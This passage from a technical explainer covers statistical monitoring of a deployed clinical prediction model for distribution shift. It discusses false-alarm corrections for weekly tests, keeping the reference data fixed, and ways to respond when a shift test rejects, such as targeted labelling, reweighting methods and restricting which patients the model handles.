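Testing each week at 0.05/52, or about 0.1%, keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. This requires about 2.2 times as many cases for the same power, so the fourth clinic would need about 360 a week instead of 165. For monitoring with no end date, the operator can test at a level of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) in week t. These levels add up to no more than 5% however long the monitoring lasts, but after a year the weekly level is below 0.002%, and only large changes will trigger an alarm. If alarms are easy to investigate, a constant level of 1% may be more sensible,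 and would give a false alarm about once every two years.

Both corrections hold even when the weekly results are related, as they usually are because every test uses the same source records. If those records happen to understate the share of type B, every week's test is more likely to reject. A series of alarms is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent alarms, unless each test resamples the sources.

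Ranking is poorly suited to weekly use because a p-value of 0.05/52 would require 1,039 old domains. It works better as a single check before deployment.

The operator should also keep the original sources fixed. Suppose the share of type B rises by 0.01 a week, and the operator adds each week's data to the sources once they pass the test. Each new batch is then only about 0.01 outside the enlarged hull, so the test may never reject. The gap from the original sources, however, reaches 0.10 after ten weeks.

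### Responding to a rejection

A rejection does not show that the model fails, so the most direct response is to label some of the new domain's records and measure the error. A random sample estimates the overall error rate, but it may contain too few of the cases that caused the rejection. If a new case type makes up 1% of patients, a random sample of 100 will contain about one such patient. The operator can label 20 more patients of that type, then estimate the overall error rate by weighting the rate for the other patients by 99% and the rate for the new type by 1%.

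Labels can also be used to test whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. Hu and Lei train a classifier to estimate how much more likely each label is, given its input, in the old data than in the new. They rank each new record by this estimate among a separate batch of old records, with weights that correct for changes in the inputs. The ranks are evenly spread if the relationship is the same, while new records tend to rank low if it has changed.

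A small labelled sample can improve the model as well. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) combines models from several sites and gives more weight to sites where the inputs affect the outcome as they do at the target. It considers target samples of 25 to 100 patients, and the method brought no improvement without target data. Even a sample that small can take years to collect when the outcome, such as dementia, is slow to appear.

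Some sites can't share individual records but can report averages. Zhang and Rothenhäusler's method adjusts a model using only these averages, including the average outcome in each group. It adjusts the model more when the estimated random shift is strong and less when the averages come from few records. On the blood-lead data, for surveys at least ten years apart, the mean squared error fell from 0.107 to 0.074 with averages over 800 people and to 0.085 with averages over only ten. Accuracy improved even though many of the plots for these data had S-curves, so the adjustment does not require the shift to be purely random.

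If a source is missing, the operator can collect labelled data from it and retrain. The new domain can serve as that source. Its gap is then zero by construction, so later tests can detect only further changes in that domain, and the operator needs separate labelled records to check the retrained model.

Restricting the model's use is the quickest response, but the residual is a poor guide to which cases to exclude. At the fourth clinic, the obvious restriction would be to send all type-B patients to a doctor. The remaining patients would be an exact mixture of type-A and type-C patients from the old clinics, so the mixture test would pass. But the error rate of the model in the earlier examples would rise from 6.75% to 7.25% on the patients it still handles, because type B was easier than average. It is better to exclude groups that have no labelled data, or whose labelled samples show too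 many errors.
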